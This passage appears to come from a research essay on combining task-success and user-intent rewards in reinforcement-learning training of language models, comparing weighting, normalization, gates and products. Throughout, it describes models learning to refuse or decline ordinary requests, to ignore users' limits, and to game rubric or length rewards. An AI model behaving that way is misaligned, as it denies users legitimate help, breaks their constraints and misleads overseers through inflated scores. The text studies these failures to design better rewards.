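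3. Check every test rollout for both success and intent, using a more accurate judge than the one in training.
4. Compare how often each model achieves both, only one or neither.

If the model trained on both terms violates more limits than the starting model, the researchers should check whether the training judge caught those violations. If the judge caught them and they still increased the total reward, the penalty was too small. If the judge missed them, the problem is in how intent was measured.

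Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Wei, Su and colleagues checked each response on both terms, but trained on one reward at a time. *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025) trains on both kinds of reward, but scores constraints on instruction prompts and correctness on reasoning prompts, so it never scores a single response on both.

Sun and colleagues ran the closest comparison, using agents that asked users about vague requests. Training on success alone made the agent follow fewer of the users' preferences than it had before training. Adding the two intent terms made it follow far more, with almost no loss of success. But every simulated user had a preference, so the experiment didn't test an intent term that rarely applies.

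## Can reweighting or normalizing the terms prevent it?

If a model collects the intent reward and neglects the task, developers can lower the weight on intent or rescale the two terms so that neither dominates the updates. Either change can help when training is failing to find a better policy, but not when the balanced option never earns the highest total, as in the toy example.

### When no weight works

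No weighting makes a careful attempt the best policy in the toy example. With a weight of 1 on success and w on intent, a careful attempt earns 0.6w + 0.2 on average, declining earns w, and ignoring the user's wishes earns 0.1w + 0.5. A careful attempt beats declining only if w is below 0.5 and beats ignoring the user's wishes only if w is above 0.6, so it can't beat both.

Changing the weight during training doesn't help either. Suppose the model declines 60% of the time and ignores the user's wishes the other 40%. Its average intent score is 0.64 and its average success score is 0.2. Its total is therefore 0.64w + 0.2, which is higher than a careful attempt's total at every positive weight. The user would probably prefer careful attempts, because 12% of them earn both terms, compared with 2% of the mixture's responses. A weighted sum depends only on the two averages, so it gives no extra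 credit for earning both terms in the same response.

The toy example illustrates a general result in multi-objective optimization. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option improves one objective without making another worse, and the Pareto front is the set of scores that such options achieve. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) explains that a weighted sum finds only the points on the front's convex hull, its outer boundary with any dents bridged over. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the geometric reason. If each option is plotted with intent on one axis and success on the other, the weights set the slope of a straight line, and maximizing the sum means sliding that line outward until it touches the last option. If an option lies in a dent between two others, the line always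 reaches at least one of those two after it. The careful attempt lies in such a dent, just inside the line between declining and ignoring the user. Trying more weights doesn't remove this limitation, as *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) notes for the design of physical structures.

### Why a smaller weight can change nothing

Changing the weight may have little effect even when a suitable weight exists, as it would if careful attempts succeeded 30% of the time. The best-known example is a mathematics experiment with a length limit, published by Liu and colleagues in January 2026. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, using 16 rollouts per question. In the smallest model, correctness recovered from an early dip, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest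 responses started to grow.

The researchers then kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on the AIME competition problems.

| Weight on length (GRPO) | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% |
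| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% |

Only the lowest weight clearly increased the share of overlong responses, and even then the share was far below its level before training. Accuracy rose slightly with each cut in the weight, so the weight may have had some effect, but average accuracy over five mathematics tests stayed between 67.8% and 68.8% at all four weights.

One likely reason is that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the length term's weight, which is also why the size of CALIF's bonus mattered little. When every rollout in a group is wrong, the length term produces the same advantages at any positive weight.

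The weight can also cancel when correctness varies. If two rollouts are correct but too long and the other six are wrong but short, any length weight below 1 gives the correct ones an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The size of the weight matters only in groups with at least three different totals. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives a similar result for a different side reward, whose coefficient approximately cancels when the main reward is constant within a group but generally doesn't when it varies.

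A small side reward can even ruin training in this way. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) trained agents on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Completing a task earned 10 points. At each step, the agent also predicted what it would observe next, and it earned a small reward when its predictions became more accurate. This reward doesn't measure intent, but it was easy to earn, because the agent could stay in familiar, predictable situations. When every rollout in a group failed the task, most of the differences between their scores came from this reward.

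Wang tried coefficients of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01. In all three runs, the success rate ended at 1% or less, compared with 49.5% for an agent trained without the prediction reward. When Wang kept the prediction reward but stopped dividing by the standard deviation, the success rate ended at 51.6%. Nothing else changed, so this is strong evidence that the division caused the collapse.

### Normalizing each term separately

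Liu and colleagues kept the division but applied it to each term before adding them. Their method is called Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), and it works as follows:

1. For each term, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by the term's weight and add them together.
3. Normalize the sums over the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more terms doesn't make the updates larger.

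The first two steps resemble MO-GRPO, the method that prevented the loss of accuracy in the translation experiments.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with groups of two rollouts and two terms, each term worth 0 or 1. The rollouts have totals of 0 and 1 in one group and 0 and 2 in another, where the better rollout earned both terms. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups, although earning both terms is a greater achievement. (The formula given earlier would give −1 and 1, but Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which is larger.) Before the final normalization, GDPO gives −0.71 and 0.71 in the first group and −1.41 and 1.41 in the second.

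Normalizing the terms separately also gives a rare success a larger advantage. In an earlier example, one rollout in a group of eight succeeded without earning the intent term, four earned the intent term by refusing, and three earned nothing. GRPO gave the success and each refusal the same advantage, 0.77. Under GDPO, the success gets 2.65 for the success term and −1 for intent, totalling 1.65. Each refusal gets −0.38 for success and 1 for intent, totalling 0.62. Training still makes refusals more likely, but it now reinforces the success more than any single refusal.

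However, GDPO doesn't separate every pair of outcomes that GRPO scores the same. Liu and colleagues give the example of three rollouts that score 1, 1 and 0 on one term and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Each total is 1, so GRPO gives every rollout an advantage of zero. They write that GDPO would give nonzero advantages, but with equal weights the two normalized terms cancel. When half the rollouts in a group earn each term, the terms also cancel for any rollout that earns only one, so a polite refusal and a job finished against the user's instructions would still get the same advantage.

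In the mathematics experiments, GDPO was better than GRPO on both measures for all three models. The table shows AIME accuracy, with the share of responses over the length limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
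| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO recovered nearly all the accuracy that GRPO had lost in the smallest model, but only about a quarter of it in Qwen3. The models still learned the easy term first. The length score reached its maximum just as quickly, and correctness dipped early under both methods. Lowering the weight on length had little more effect than before. In the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.2% to 1.5% of AIME responses were too long at weights of 0.5 and above, and 3.9% were too long at 0.25.

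Liu and colleagues also trained models to call software tools, using a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. They compared GRPO, GDPO, and a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, averaging the results over five runs.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
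| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

Without the division, the smaller model learned to call tools about as accurately as with ordinary GRPO but never produced the correct format. In Wang's result, removing the division rescued the agent. The size of the terms probably explains the difference, because a term with a small range has little influence without the division. That was useful when the small term was a distracting prediction reward, but harmful when it rewarded a format the developers wanted. So a developer who removes the division needs to check that the intent term's range is large enough for the model to learn from it.

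### What normalization cannot do

Normalization can make a rare reward count for more, but only if at least one rollout in the group earns it. When none does, Wang and colleagues set the advantage for that reward to zero. A model that succeeds 1% of the time therefore learns nothing about success from about 92% of its groups of eight. The tool-calling model had a better chance of learning format. It formatted 4.74% of its outputs correctly at the start, so about 18% of groups of four would contain at least one correctly formatted output.

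GDPO also cannot make the careful attempt the best option in the toy example, because dividing each term by its own standard deviation is another way of choosing weights, and no weights work there. If the model always makes careful attempts, the standard deviation is 0.49 for intent and 0.40 for success. Dividing by these gives intent 0.82 times the weight of success, so declining scores highest. With equal initial weights and large groups, declining also scores highest for every other mix of the three options the model might choose.

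Normalizing each term separately can also preserve the influence of a term that the model has almost mastered. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts stay within the length limit. The one that exceeds it gets a length advantage of −3.87, so even a correct answer may become less likely because it was slightly too long. He and colleagues argue that GDPO still leaves an imbalance because models learn terms at different speeds. Once a model has learned a term, they write, the remaining differences in that term's scores behave as noise.

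### Weights that change during training

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed reducing a term's weight as it becomes saturated. Their method, SA-MRPO, first normalizes each term as GDPO does. It then multiplies the term's weight by

(1 − s)^γ

where s is the term's saturation, from 0 to 1, and γ controls how strongly saturation reduces the weight. Setting γ to 0 gives GDPO. Suppose length is 95% saturated and correctness is 45% saturated. With γ = 0.75, the factors are about 0.11 and 0.64, so correctness has six times the weight of length.

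This can change whether the update encourages a particular rollout. Suppose a short but wrong answer has an advantage of 1 for length and −0.6 for correctness. GDPO adds these to get 0.4, so the answer becomes more likely. With the same saturation levels, SA-MRPO makes the answer less likely if γ is above about 0.21.

Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model to answer correctly under a stricter length target. The length reward started to fall at 1,024 tokens and reached zero at 2,048. On problems similar to the training set, GRPO raised the length score from 0.419 to 0.973 but lowered correctness from 0.327 to 0.296, which is close to a typical lopsided policy. GDPO reached 0.997 for length and 0.448 for correctness. SA-MRPO had a lower length score than either, at 0.923, but the highest correctness, at 0.533.

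The next table shows results on four mathematics tests. SAW, from He and colleagues, weights each term by how much its scores vary relative to their average.

| Training | Average accuracy | AIME accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 50.0% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 8.3% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 22.2% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 25.6% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 28.3% | 856 |

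SA-MRPO had the highest average accuracy, although its lead over SAW was only slightly larger than the variation between training runs. It was the only method here to beat the untrained model. But it lost more than 20 points on AIME, the hardest test. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because hard problems often need long solutions. The comparison with GRPO is less certain than the others, since the GRPO runs also included a format reward and a KL penalty.

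In other mathematics experiments, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons but produced more overlong responses in 10. On coding problems, it improved the share of tests passed on three of four benchmarks. Most of these comparisons favoured the harder term, as intended, but the method doesn't guarantee that the model keeps what it has learned about the easier one.

The rule also treats a low score as a sign that there is something left to learn. If the judge misses good behaviour, a term looks less saturated than it is. Wang and colleagues tested this by setting the length reward to zero for about 30% of responses, regardless of quality. Correctness fell by 5.9 percentage points under GDPO, which uses fixed weights, and by 2.1 points under SA-MRPO, which uses adaptive ones. Each figure comes from a single run.

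The toy example shows another way the rule can fail. If the model declines every request, the intent score reaches its maximum and its weight drops to zero, so ignoring the user earns more reward than declining. As the model ignores the user more often, the intent score falls and its weight rises again. With γ = 1, the two options earn equal reward when the model declines about half the time and ignores the user's wishes the other half. The average intent and success scores are then more even than before, but the model no longer makes careful attempts.

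Other methods adjust the weights using the model's updates. Lu and colleagues estimate how much the model's learning on each term contributes to overall improvement and shift weight towards the more useful terms. With Qwen3-8B, this gave better combinations of accuracy, length and clarity than three sets of fixed weights.

The choice of model may explain much of that success. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) later compared nine ways of combining rewards, including this one. On Qwen3-1.7B, most methods improved accuracy, length and clarity together. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, accuracy usually rose and then fell while the other scores improved. Accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B also fell, from 0.67 to 0.51, under the method that had worked for Qwen3-8B.

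To check whether the other terms were responsible, Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on accuracy alone. Accuracy ended at 0.535, compared with 0.359 when they added length and clarity terms with equal weights. In another experiment, a model's score for following constraints rose by 0.19 while its helpfulness fell by 0.04.

Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, tracks whether rollouts with high advantages also score well on each term. If this link becomes too weak for a term, COVER raises that term's weight. On the mathematics problems, the best setting raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 by giving accuracy 74% of the total weight. That gain closed less than half the gap between training on all three terms and training on accuracy alone. COVER failed to stop a collapse in summarization, where summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. The shorter summaries contained fewer unsupported claims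 but left out most of the content. Lu and Jiang think COVER works best when a score declines gradually, because the weights then have time to adjust.

### When separate normalization made training worse

Separate normalization gives every term a substantial influence, including terms that should have little. For example, normalizing the prediction reward separately prevented the complete collapse of Wang's household agents, but they still succeeded on only 27.9% and 32.1% of tasks in the final tests of two runs. Agents trained without the prediction reward averaged 44.1%.

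Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports similarly poor results with a search agent. Its reward had five parts: the correctness of the answer, whether the retrieved sources supported it, the cost of searching, redundant searches, and a penalty for certain actions. Verma normalized the parts separately in four versions of the training. The first failed, the second became unstable and crashed, the third ran out of memory at around step 213 without learning anything, and the fourth showed no learning by about step 250. None beat the earlier version, which combined the parts into one score before normalizing. Verma developed this method, also called GDPO, separately from Liu and colleagues' method, so these runs don't directly test theirs.

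Verma blames the relationships between the parts. A thorough search tends to produce a better-supported answer but also costs more, so an update that improves one part can worsen another. The signal from correctness also became weaker, and arithmetic supports this explanation. If five uncorrelated terms have equal weights and the same standard deviation, each has a correlation of only about 0.45 with the total. A developer who had made correctness dominant by giving it a larger range would lose that advantage after normalization and would have to restore it with explicit weights.

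The evidence against separate normalization is still limited. Verma's successful version also rewarded good search behaviour only when the answer was correct, and it used a separate technique to keep the agent's responses varied. The failed versions changed more than the normalization, and one of them stopped because of a hardware limit. Verma noticed that the number of search steps per question in these runs rose sharply about 15 training steps before the reward fell, so a developer watching only the total score would have noticed the problem late.

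## Can gates, products or minimums prevent it?

A weighted sum gives no extra credit to a response that earns both terms, so no weighting favoured the careful attempt in the toy example. A developer can add that credit by making the terms depend on each other. A gate counts one term only when another is satisfied. A product multiplies the two terms, so a zero on either makes the reward zero. A minimum uses the lower of the two scores as the reward.

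### The toy example under each scheme

The table gives the average reward per rollout for the three options. I is the intent term and S is the success term. Careful attempts earn both terms in 12% of rollouts, and finishing while ignoring the user's wishes earns both in 5%.

| Scheme | Reward | Careful attempt | Declining | Ignoring the user | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | I + S | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 | Declining |
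| Intent paid only on success | S + S·I | 0.32 | 0 | 0.55 | Ignoring the user |
| Success paid only when intent is met | I + I·S | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.15 | Declining |
| Product | I·S | 0.12 | 0 | 0.05 | Careful attempt |
| Minimum | min(I, S) | 0.12 | 0 | 0.05 | Careful attempt |

A gate that rewards intent only on success gives refusals nothing, but it can replace a model that refuses everything with one that ignores the user's limits. Under this gate, ignoring the user gets the highest average reward, because half of those rollouts succeed and each success gets a full point however the model achieved it. The opposite gate, which rewards success only when the model respects the user's intent, removes the reward for ignoring the user, but declining still gets a full point for intent.

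Either gate can work if the bonus is large enough. If the bonus for meeting the user's wishes on a successful rollout has weight w, the reward is S + w·S·I, and the careful attempt ranks first once w exceeds about 4.3. With the opposite gate, w must exceed about 3.3. As w grows, the ungated point matters less and the reward behaves more like the product. *StructReward* (2026), a method for training models to reason about text and images, weights its gated term heavily. A correct answer earns 0.25, and sound reasoning steps can add about three times that, but only if the answer is correct.

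The product and the minimum are equal when both scores are 0 or 1, but can differ when the scores are graded. A response with 0.9 for intent and 0.5 for success gets 0.45 from the product and 0.5 from the minimum. Raising the intent score to 1.0 raises the product to 0.5 but leaves the minimum unchanged, so the minimum doesn't reward further improvement on the easier score. However, the minimum compares the two scores directly, which is a drawback when one judge is stricter than the other. If a strict judge rarely gives more than 0.6 for success and a lenient one usually gives 1.0 for intent, the minimum is nearly always the success score.

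Some rewards use a veto, a check that can cancel the rest of the reward. *CARE* (2026) multiplies a response's score on a list of quality criteria by several 0-or-1 checks, so a single violation reduces the reward to zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) cancels the reward if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. The effect of a veto depends on what it multiplies. If an intent check I multiplies only the success score S, the reward is the product I × S. If it multiplies a total that already includes points for intent, the reward is (I + S) × I. For 0-or-1 terms this equals I + I × S, and declining is again the better strategy.

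### Scoring simple policies before training

A developer can catch many of these reversals before training by writing a few crude policies, such as refusing every request, always asking a question, returning an empty answer in the required format, or finishing by the quickest route regardless of limits. The developer scores each one with the real reward on a sample of training prompts and compares the results with the scores of the base policy's ordinary attempts. If a crude policy scores higher, training will probably move towards it. The test can't rule out shortcuts that nobody thought to write down.

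The toy calculation assumes accurate checkers, so it is important to use the real ones. On τ-bench's airline tasks, where an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the time, adding the two scores put inaction ahead of a careful agent, 1.38 to 1.30. Multiplying them would reverse the order, but only by 0.40 to 0.38, assuming the careful agent's two scores are independent. Multiplication hardly helps when the success check itself rewards inaction.

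*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) applied a similar test to medical advice. Before training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 cases and measured how three kinds of reward changed. For the usual reward, a judge checked each answer against a list of criteria and added up the points. The second reward grouped the same criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, which amounts to a product within each group. The third, ProRubric, also rewrote each group as a single description and added a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care.

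| Edit to the answer | Sum | Grouped criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved each reward by about one point, so the smallest changes in the table may be noise. The summed reward rose substantially when an answer name-dropped and barely fell when it left out the key advice.

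As the edits suggested, training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the summed reward raised its coverage of the kind of criteria used in training from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score on separate criteria written by physicians from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss. ProRubric raised coverage to 35.0 and the physicians' score to 36.8, still far below the 54.1 the model scored before training. One reason may be that ProRubric still adds the groups' scores, so a model can make up for failing one group by satisfying another.

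### Paying for intent only after success

Most experiments with gates give the reward for an easier term only when the model succeeds. Liu and colleagues tried this after finding that lowering the weight on length had little effect. Under their new reward, S + S·I, a response received the point for length only if its answer was also correct. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model.

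| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over the limit | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with the gate | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GDPO with the gate | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

The gate removed the reward for short wrong answers, so the model no longer shortened everything abruptly at the start of training, and correctness dipped only slightly. With GDPO, AIME accuracy ended above its level before training, which no ungated version achieved, but more responses were overlong. With GRPO, the model exceeded the limit far more often and its average accuracy didn't change, so the gate worked well only alongside GDPO's separate normalization. The gate also made the weights more useful for controlling length. Cutting the weight on the gated length term from 1.0 to 0.25 steadily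 increased the share of overlong responses, whereas the same cuts had erratic effects without the gate.

Verma reports a more severe failure without a gate. The search agent's early reward was the sum of five parts, so the agent could earn points for supporting its answer well and searching efficiently even when the answer was wrong. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training reward climbed to about 0.50, while the share of held-out questions with an exactly correct answer fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. By then the agent was making about one search per question, and its score for using the retrieved text was about 88%. The run collapsed at step 1,302 as responses became too long, and it collapsed again at step 1,416 even with the length limit doubled.

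Verma then changed the reward to

R = F + F·σ(F)·B

Here F scores the word overlap between the answer and the reference answer from 0 to 1, σ is the sigmoid function, and B combines the four terms for search behaviour. The factor F·σ(F) acts as a gradual gate. It is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect match. According to Verma, the agent then no longer earned more reward by getting worse at the task.

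A smooth gate helps because it gives partial credit. Two rollouts with F at 0.3 and 0.5 receive different credit for good searching, while a gate that opened only for perfect answers would give both of them none. Verma argues that a smooth gate works better than an abrupt one partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. This can't be the reason, because policy-gradient methods such as GRPO never differentiate the reward. They treat it as a fixed number attached to a finished rollout and differentiate only the log-probability of the response, so sudden jumps in the reward are no obstacle.

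Verma's gate also has a weakness that matters for intent. When an answer is wrong, the gate removes the three behaviour penalties as well as the one bonus, so a wrong answer scores the same after fifteen redundant searches as after one. If the penalty were for reading private files, an agent could read them without penalty in every rollout that failed. A penalty for harmful behaviour should be outside the gate so that it also applies to failed rollouts.

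All of this comes from one practitioner's runs on a small budget. In a later comparison, a version without the gate performed worse but didn't collapse, so the gate may not be what prevents a collapse. The accuracy figures are also uncertain, because two tests of the same later model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of about 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma hasn't explained this difference, which is larger than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9%.

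Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, ran a cleaner comparison. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge which of two long answers was better, using search tools to check the facts. A correct judgement earned 1 point. Choosing suitable tools earned up to 0.5 more, but only if the judgement was correct. The results for the other versions were:

- Without the gate, the model searched excessively in both training and testing, apparently because it earned points for searching even when its judgement was wrong.
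- Without any reward for tools, it avoided searching, and its judgements got noticeably worse.
- With the gate and twice the weight on tools, its accuracy didn't change significantly.

Using tools well helps a model reach a correct judgement, so the two reward terms in this experiment rarely conflict. The user's wishes can conflict with success, and a gate in this direction is riskier when they do.

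### When this gate is enough

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, tested a real request from the user, that the model solve a mathematics problem in a particular language. They started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already learned from worked solutions in six languages. With C for a correct answer and L for the share of the reasoning in the requested language, they used three rewards:

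- **Success only:** C
- **Sum:** 0.7C + 0.3L
- **Gate:** C × (0.7 + 0.3L)

One run used the success-only reward throughout, and another started with the sum and then switched to the gate. The table gives averages for five non-English languages. The last column is the share of responses that were correct, complete and in the requested language.

| Training | Correct | In the requested language | Unfinished | All conditions met |
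|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 61.4% | 99.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% |
| Success only | 60.5% | 8.7% | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| Sum, then gate | 60.1% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 60.0% |

When the researchers rewarded only success, the model went back to reasoning in English, giving up what the user had asked for. While they used the sum of the two rewards, wrong answers in the right language received between 44% and 82% of all the reward, so they switched to the gate.

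After the switch, the model kept to the requested language even though a correct answer in English still earned 0.7. A correct answer in the requested language earns 1.0, so using that language gives a higher expected reward as long as it preserves more than 70% of the model's chance of being correct. Here it seems to have barely reduced that chance, which may explain the result. In the toy example, respecting the user's wishes lowers the success rate from 50% to 20%, and a bonus that at most doubles the reward can't make up for that. This gate is therefore reasonable when obeying the user barely affects success, but a poor choice when a forbidden shortcut makes success much easier.

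The experiment did each run only once, and the gated phase also used a shorter response limit and larger batches. No run used the sum for as long as the gated phase lasted, so it isn't clear whether the sum would eventually have damaged accuracy. The gate didn't raise the share of responses that met all the conditions, which was about 60% before and after.

### Products with graded scores

A product can treat success as a matter of degree. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) multiplied the task score by a factor that shrinks as a response gets longer:

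R × 1 / (1 + αℓ/ℓ̄)

R is the task score, ℓ is the length of the response, ℓ̄ is the average length in its group, and α sets the strength of the length effect. If α is 1, a correct answer of average length earns 0.5 and one twice as long earns 0.33. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length. The length factor never reaches zero, so only failing the task can reduce the reward to zero.

To see how this changes training, write K for the length factor. The difference between a rollout's reward and the group's average is then

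R(K − μK) + μK(R − μR) − Cov(R, K)

where μ marks a group average. The length difference K − μK is multiplied by the rollout's own task score, so brevity counts fully for a correct answer and not at all for a wrong one. In a sum, the same difference has a fixed weight, whatever the response achieved. When the researchers added the length term instead of multiplying by it, the task score fell at every weight they tried. With the product, it kept rising.

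After 800 steps, training with the product gave 44.0% accuracy on AIME, using an average of 8,760 tokens, compared with 41.0% and 12,885 tokens for ordinary GRPO. An older method subtracts a length penalty only from correct answers. At its stronger setting, it scored 60.5% on MATH500, an easier test, compared with 87.2% for GRPO. The researchers attribute the drop to a bias towards shallow reasoning on easier problems. A gate therefore doesn't guarantee that the model stays accurate, because the penalty can still shorten correct solutions until the model starts making mistakes.

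### Too little to learn from

Products and minimums reward only rollouts that do well on both terms, and these can be very rare. If a model succeeds 1% of the time and independently meets the user's wishes half the time, only 0.5% of rollouts get any reward. About 4% of groups of eight then contain a rewarded rollout, and the model learns nothing from the other groups. With a sum, it would have learned something about intent from 99% of the groups.

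The product also weakens the incentive to improve. If the terms are independent, the expected reward is the probability of meeting the user's wishes times the probability of success. When the probability of success is 1%, raising the first probability from 50% to 60% adds only 0.001 to the expected reward, compared with 0.1 if the terms were summed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* derives the same rule for any number of criteria, with improvement on each one raising the expected reward in proportion to the chance that the model meets all the others.

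Learning nothing is still better than learning to refuse. When a group contains only refusals and failed attempts, a sum can reinforce the refusals. The product gives every rollout in that group a score of zero, so the model doesn't change and has more time to find a success. For tasks where the success score is almost always zero, Verma recommends first training on good examples, giving partial credit or starting with easier problems. Another option is to start with a sum and switch to a gate, as in the language experiment, but the switch should happen before the model has learned to neglect the harder term.

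### Mistakes by the checker

When one term can cancel the other, a mistake in measuring either one affects the whole reward. If the intent judge wrongly flags a response that does everything right, the response loses only the intent point under a sum, but under a product it gets zero, the same as a complete failure. If another rollout in a group of eight earns the reward and the rest fail, GRPO gives the flagged response an advantage of −0.38, so training makes a perfect response less likely. The problem gets worse as a reward multiplies more checks. With five checks that each pass a good response 90% of the time, only 59% of good responses would earn anything if the mistakes were independent.

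Missed violations are more dangerous, because they can change which option wins. Suppose the judge catches a share d of violations in the toy example and never raises a false alarm. Under the product, the average rewards are

- careful attempt: 0.2 × (1 − 0.4d)
- ignoring the user: 0.5 × (1 − 0.9d)

Multiplying the intent and success rewards fixes the toy example only if the judge is fairly reliable. The careful attempt ranks first only if the judge catches more than about 81% of violations. If it catches 40%, ignoring the user earns 0.32 and the careful attempt earns 0.17. Before training, it is therefore especially worth testing crude policies that break the user's rules.

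### When every rollout succeeds

A gate restricts rewards for failures, so when every rollout in a group succeeds, it has no effect and the gated term determines the entire ranking. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three models trained on mathematics, coding, instruction following and writing. Each task had a main score for success and a gated reward for length. If a response's success score was below one half, the gate limited its length score to the minimum of the two scores.

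In one example, GDPO is applied to a group of eight rollouts. If all eight are correct and one has a length score 0.01 lower than the rest, normalization gives that rollout an advantage of −2.47. If four are correct with full length scores and four are wrong, each wrong rollout gets −1.87. A correct answer can therefore be penalized more for being slightly too long than a wrong answer is for being wrong. Late in training, every rollout was correct in 16% of one model's mathematics groups.

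Removing the gated terms raised mathematics scores by more than seven points in every model but lowered writing scores by more than four. The researchers' method, CONCUR, keeps the terms but adjusts their normalized scores within each group so that a gated term can no longer favour a response with a lower success score over one with a higher score. In the default version, a gated term also can't distinguish between responses with full success scores. CONCUR's average results over 15 benchmarks were more than four points higher than GDPO's.

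On mathematics, CONCUR nearly ignores the length limit. All correct answers have the same success score, so the method discards any difference in length between them, and their average length score fell during training. That may be acceptable when the gated term only saves tokens. It would defeat the purpose if the term measured whether an agent stayed within its permissions, because a successful rollout that broke the user's rules should receive a much lower reward than one that followed them.

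### Justified refusals

Some tasks are impossible within the user's limits, and the right response is to stop and explain. Multiplying the intent and success rewards gives this response zero unless the success term counts it as a success. In the toy example, declining earns 0 while ignoring the user earns 0.05, so when a request has no permitted solution, the product would give a higher reward for breaking the rules than for declining.

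If the developer knows which training tasks are impossible, the success term can reward declining them. OpenAI's safe-completion reward, which multiplies helpfulness by safety, does something similar by counting a useful refusal as helpful. If the developer doesn't know, a small fixed reward for declining can work. In the toy example, any value between 0.05 and 0.12 ranks the careful attempt first, declining second and ignoring the user last. On a harder request where attempts succeed only 5% of the time, a careful attempt would earn both terms in 3% of rollouts, so a reward of 0.08 would make declining the best choice. The reward for declining sets how likely complete success must be before the model should try, much as the penalty for wrong answers sets a threshold for answering questions.

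That range is narrow and depends on the model's current abilities. A reward of 0.2 for declining would make it the best option on the original request. Also, when no rollout in a GRPO group earns both terms, any reward for declining, however small, gives refusals a positive advantage, as it does for abstentions on factual questions.

### Log-sigmoid sums

The idea of requiring a response to be good in every respect is older than most of these experiments. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, combined rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness as

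u = Σ log σ(rᵢ − rᵢʳᵉᶠ)

For each quality i, rᵢ is the response's score and rᵢʳᵉᶠ is the score of a reference response that is good enough. The sigmoid σ converts the difference between them into the probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities equals the logarithm of their product, so if the judgements of each quality are independent, u is the log-probability that the response is good in every respect.

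Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on both qualities, and another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Their raw scores add up to the same total. Under the transformed reward, the probabilities multiply to 0.81 and 0.45, so the balanced response does better. The transformation also limits the reward for improving a quality that is already strong. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference can make a response ten times as likely under the raw reward, but only about 1% more likely under the transformed one.

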